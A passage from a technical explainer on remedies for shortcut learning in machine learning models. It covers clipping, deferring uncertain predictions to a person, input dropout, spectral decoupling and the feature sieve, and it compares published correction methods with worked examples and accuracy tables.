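Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. If software clips floor areas at 200 square metres, the largest in the training data, model A receives 200 instead of 1,076 for the mistyped home and predicts 600. This is much closer to the true price of 300 than the unclipped prediction of 3,228. But it is still double the true price, and it no longer looks wrong, because several homes in the town sell for 600.

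Model B's final prediction depends on where the clipping takes place. Clipping the area to 200 gives 1.5 × 200 + 37.5 × 4 = 450, because the correct room count still contributes, while clipping the prediction at 600 gives 600.

Both versions make predictions worse when an unusual value is correct. If price continued to follow area, a real home of 300 square metres would be worth 900, but model A would value it at 600. Aguilar and colleagues observed a similar error in TabPFN, a pretrained model for data tables whose predictions stay within the range of outcomes it has been given. It was given examples of x² for x between 1 and 2, and its error was about 85% for x between 2 and 10, where the true values rise from 4 to 100.

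Clipping is most useful when any extreme value would cause immediate damage, as in the climate simulations that crashed without limits. Valuation software should at least record when it clips a value, because clipping hides the absurd price that could otherwise alert users to a problem.

The alternative is to refuse to predict and pass the case to a person. This is worthwhile if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the model's answer is badly wrong, L is the loss from acting on it, and c is the cost of a manual check. If a bad valuation costs 300 thousand and an inspection costs 0.5 thousand, refusing pays whenever p is above one in 600. A person who looked at the mistyped home would probably find the error in seconds.

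The rule requires a good estimate of p. Limiting each input separately misses unusual combinations, but limiting combinations blocks more valid cases. Training a network to refuse has a similar drawback. The vision-language models that learned to reject mismatched images also began to reject some correct ones.

### Dropping inputs at random during training

Clipping and refusing to predict leave the model's dependence unchanged. Input dropout is meant to prevent that dependence by hiding each input in a random share of the training cases, so that the network has to learn from the others.

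Its effect on a linear model of the town's prices can be calculated. Suppose training replaces each input with its average in a share d of cases, independently, and enlarges the remaining deviations from the average by 1 / (1 − d) to compensate, as standard dropout does. The lowest average loss then occurs when each input has the weight

150 × (1 − d) / (2 − d)

per standard deviation. The two weights are equal, and they don't depend on whether the clerk records area in square metres or hectares. Dropout thus removes the tie that let the choice of units decide between A, B and C. As d approaches zero, the solution approaches model B.

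With 10% dropout, the model predicts a price of 1,691 for the mistyped home, compared with 3,228 for A and 1,764 for B. Its typical error on ordinary homes is 8 thousand, while A and B have none. With 50% dropout, the prediction for the mistyped home falls to 1,301, but the typical error on ordinary homes rises to 50 thousand. The model now responds less to both inputs, so its predictions are too high for small homes and too low for large ones.

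A larger network might avoid this loss of accuracy by learning to detect when area is hidden, then using the room count in those cases and area alone in all others. It would handle an empty area field but not an area entered in square feet.

### Spectral decoupling

Spectral decoupling, the proposed remedy for gradient starvation, adds a penalty on large scores to the loss:

loss = −ln p + (λ/2) × score²

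The earlier logistic example had inputs 3y and y. Training with the penalty changes their weights in proportion to 3(q − λm) and (q − λm), where m is the margin and q is the probability of the wrong class. The first weight still grows three times as fast as the second, so the first input still supplies nine tenths of the margin.

The penalty limits the model's confidence but doesn't change which input dominates. With λ = 0.1, training stops at a margin of 1.63, where the model gives the correct class a probability of 84%. If the first input then points to the wrong class, the model gives that class a probability of 79%, compared with 98% for the model without the penalty at a margin of 5.

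The penalty can change the balance between inputs when some cases are harder than others. It reduces scores that are already large, while harder cases continue to train the network to use other inputs. This may be why the penalty restored the curved boundary in the original experiments on gradient starvation.

The 2026 analysis by Lim and colleagues showed that large clusters can keep their advantage even under a strong penalty. The team checked its theory by training a small ReLU network to classify four clusters at equal distances from zero. Cluster size did not affect the boundary when the clusters were tight, but the boundary tilted in favour of the larger clusters when the points were more scattered. Many real data sets are scattered in this way, so a network may still rely mainly on a common shortcut despite a penalty on its scores.

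### The feature sieve

The feature sieve is meant to erase easy features inside the network so that it has to learn harder ones. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) attached a small classifier to one of the early layers. This classifier learns to predict the class from the information available there, without changing the main network. At regular intervals, training freezes the small classifier and adjusts the early layers to bring its output as close as possible to equal probabilities for every class.

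The method works without anyone having to name the shortcut. For activities with typical backgrounds, such as climbing on rocks, it raised accuracy on photographs with unusual backgrounds from 35.3% to 65.8%. On a set of photographs that ordinary networks often misclassify, it raised accuracy from 24.9% to 40.0%.

However, the method requires choosing where to attach the small classifier, how large to make it, and how strongly and how often to erase features. Tiwari and Shenoy chose these settings by accuracy on validation data. When they used some of the unusual backgrounds for validation, accuracy in the activity test reached 72.1%. If the shortcut still works in the validation set, accuracy there is a less reliable basis for choosing the settings, because erasing the shortcut can lower it.

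### Correction methods under the same conditions

Developers usually test a correction method on data they choose themselves, so published results are hard to compare. Delzer and Bender applied five methods to the same faulty networks, using nine data sets that included the pictures of squares, faces with a watermark, and tissue from two hospitals. Eight of the nine sets had only 800 training and 200 validation pictures, and the shortcut pointed to the wrong class in as few as eight of the training pictures.

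- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every combination of class and shortcut.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes that component from every case.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction but adds a penalty on the network's sensitivity to it.
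- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** generates altered pictures that change the network's answer. A teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the picture joins the training data with its original label.

The table gives averages over the nine data sets when the methods had correct information about the shortcut. The first accuracy column weights all groups equally, and the second covers the group with the lowest accuracy.

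| Method | What it needs to know | All groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training cases | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Shortcut labels for a sample | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Shortcut labels for a sample | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | A teacher who can judge altered pictures | 84.1% | 63.4% |

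CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine data sets. On one set of tissue images it gave no improvement, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The ranking needs some caution because Bender helped to develop CFKD, and its teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. A human expert in that role might make more mistakes. DFR was at a particular disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining on fresh data, but here it usually had 32 pictures that the network already classified almost perfectly, leaving little error to learn from. On the one data set with 93 pictures per group, DFR came second, with 82.7%.

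Four of the methods need labels that show where the shortcut is present. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the similarity of their attribution maps. The labels were almost perfect when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, but SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine data sets. The usable labels mostly required a person to draw the groups by hand. In one group of 30 faces, only 20% of the watermark labels were correct. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC reached 68.8% on images of ovarian follicles, compared with 72.5% for the uncorrected network.

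Choosing the settings was also difficult, because most validation sets had only two pictures in each rare group. A network that is right half the time in such a group has a one in four chance of classifying both pictures correctly. If an analyst tries 20 settings with independent results, at least one will almost certainly get both right by luck. This problem affected the two ClArC methods most, since they have many settings to choose from.

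### When another input takes over

A successful correction can create a new dominant input. Tiwari and Shenoy trained networks on red 0s and green 1s, so colour and shape each identified the digit perfectly. They then tested the networks with either colour or shape randomised, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training | Colour randomised | Shape randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0% | 92.2% |
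| Feature sieve, set to suppress colour | 99.5% | 58.1% |

The ordinary network depended mainly on colour, and the sieve made the other network depend almost as heavily on shape. This helps if colour is likely to change, but the network still has no second input to use if shape becomes unreliable.

The new dominant input can also be a poor predictor. Another test used the same kind of digit-and-photograph pictures as Shah and colleagues. After the sieve suppressed the digit, the network depended on the photograph, since its accuracy fell to chance when the photograph was random. But when the digit was random, the network was right only 62.4% of the time.

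Deleting an input can also leave the network dependent on a different one. Without floor area, a model retrained in the town depends entirely on room count, and the drone network began to copy the drone's velocity when it no longer received its previous command.

The comparison by Delzer and Bender could not measure this effect because it tested each network against one known shortcut, although the data contained others. In one set of tissue images, a black bar covered part of a few pictures, all of healthy tissue. Correcting for the hospitals' colours would not stop a network from using the bar, and measuring accuracy across groups defined by hospital might not reveal that it did. After any repair, an analyst therefore has to retest both the input it was meant to suppress and the remaining inputs.
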